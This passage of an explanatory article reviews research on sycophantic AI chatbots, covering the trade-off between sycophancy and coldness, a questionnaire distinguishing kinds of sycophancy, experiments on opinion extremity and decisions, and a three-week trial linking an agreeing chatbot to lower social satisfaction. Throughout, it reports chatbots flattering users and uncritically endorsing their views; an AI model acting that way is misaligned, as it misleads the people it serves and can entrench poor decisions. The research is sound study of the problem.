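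Making a model less sycophantic can also make it colder. In the *FIGS* test, telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64% to 7%, but its failure rate in a separate set of conversations that tested for coldness rose from 5.5% to 42%. Yet a model can have low sycophancy without being cold. Without any such instruction, GPT-6 Astra was among the least sycophantic of the eight models and was too cold in only 0.9% of the conversations that tested for coldness. Grok 4.6, with about the same level of sycophancy, was too cold in 26%.

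Users can also tell different kinds of sycophancy apart to some extent. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire that separates uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement. When people rated chatbots built to be more or less sycophantic, ratings of the two groups of chatbots differed by more than two standard deviations on uncritical agreement but by less than half of one on excitement. A company could therefore check whether users find its chatbot too agreeable without treating every cheerful reply as a fault.

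### Political and other opinions

Sycophancy might also make people's opinions more extreme, if a chatbot keeps supplying reasons for what they already think. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, as evidence that a single conversation can make political views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the paper's results more cautiously. They say standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues, and only models that were explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, sometimes shifted what people said they believed.

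Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most informative on this question because it included decisions made without a chatbot. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double on the way, with a small chance that it would get lost. Participants first said whether they were leaning toward sending a lot or a little. Then they either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

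People who lean toward generosity and people who lean the other way made more similar choices after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. Across the 30 decisions, the two groups' choices were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and 0.81 apart after one. If agreement makes people more extreme, the gap should have grown, and 82% of the 249 researchers in a survey predicted that it would.

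The most likely explanation is that even a biased adviser can be informative. Only 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, so people also heard reasons to change their minds. The gap shrank more among those who used AI at least once a week, which suggests that people may also have learned to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm.

Extra sycophancy removed this benefit. When 77% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, the gap was almost the same as without a chat. So sycophancy pushes people toward their existing views, but in this experiment only enough to cancel out the effect of the useful information.

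These results don't settle what happens in a family dispute. Someone deciding how much of $3 to give away has no past behavior to defend and little pride at stake. A man who has made his sister-in-law cry has more to defend, and may pay less attention to the one-third of the arguments that go against him. Many of the decisions also had little to do with opinions or values, and some, such as a tax calculation, had a correct answer.

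In another experiment, described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule. In such tasks, people tend to look for examples that fit their first guess and so never find out that it is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the result as evidence that AI may strengthen this tendency. A chatbot that keeps supplying examples that fit could make someone surer of a wrong guess without saying anything false.

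Chatbots that disagree with people don't always broaden their views either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed them than after talking to either of the other two types tested. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found signs that people with extreme views may become more fixed in them when a chatbot disagrees. The researchers based this observation on reading the conversations and present it as something for others to test.

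### Three weeks of agreement

The studies of quarrels and opinions tested short encounters, but people return to the same chatbot repeatedly, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Most participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most damage there.

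People who used the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. If the effect is real, it is small, equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. They did not spend significantly less time with others, so there was no sign that the chatbot displaced time with people.

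The trial can't show whether people would have been happier with no chatbot, because the group without one answered surveys only at the start and the end, and the paper compares satisfaction only between users of different chatbots. The neutral chatbot may have improved people's social lives a little, perhaps by bringing up the other person's point of view, while the agreeing one may have had no effect.

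Ibrahim and colleagues think that the agreeing chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the agreeing chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap accounted for an estimated 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the calculation is partly circular, because feeling understood by other people is a large part of being satisfied with their company. The two answers would tend to move together whatever the cause.

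A separate experiment with 592 people supports the idea more directly. Compared with people who had used a neutral chatbot, those who had one conversation with an agreeing chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Someone who feels that way may not call a friend about it. In the three-week trial, these effects did not reduce the time people spent with others, but they might over a longer period, or they might change what people talk about with friends.

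Participants who used the agreeing chatbot also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory between conversations. In the UK trial, by contrast, participants felt less connected and understood as the month went on. This difference may be because half of the UK participants talked about politics and none of the UK chatbots were instructed to take the user's side on a personal problem.

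The agreeing chatbot did not make people happier or less humble about their own opinions than the others did. The main effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks. The trial therefore does not support the idea that lonely people are especially vulnerable to sycophancy, although few participants may have been as isolated as the most devoted users of companion apps.

A companion app could have stronger effects than these assistants. Someone who has confided in the same Replika for a year may give more weight to its opinion of her sister than to a new chatbot's, and training companions to be affectionate may also make them more agreeable. But someone acting out a story on Character.AI may not take it to heart when a fictional character criticizes his brother.
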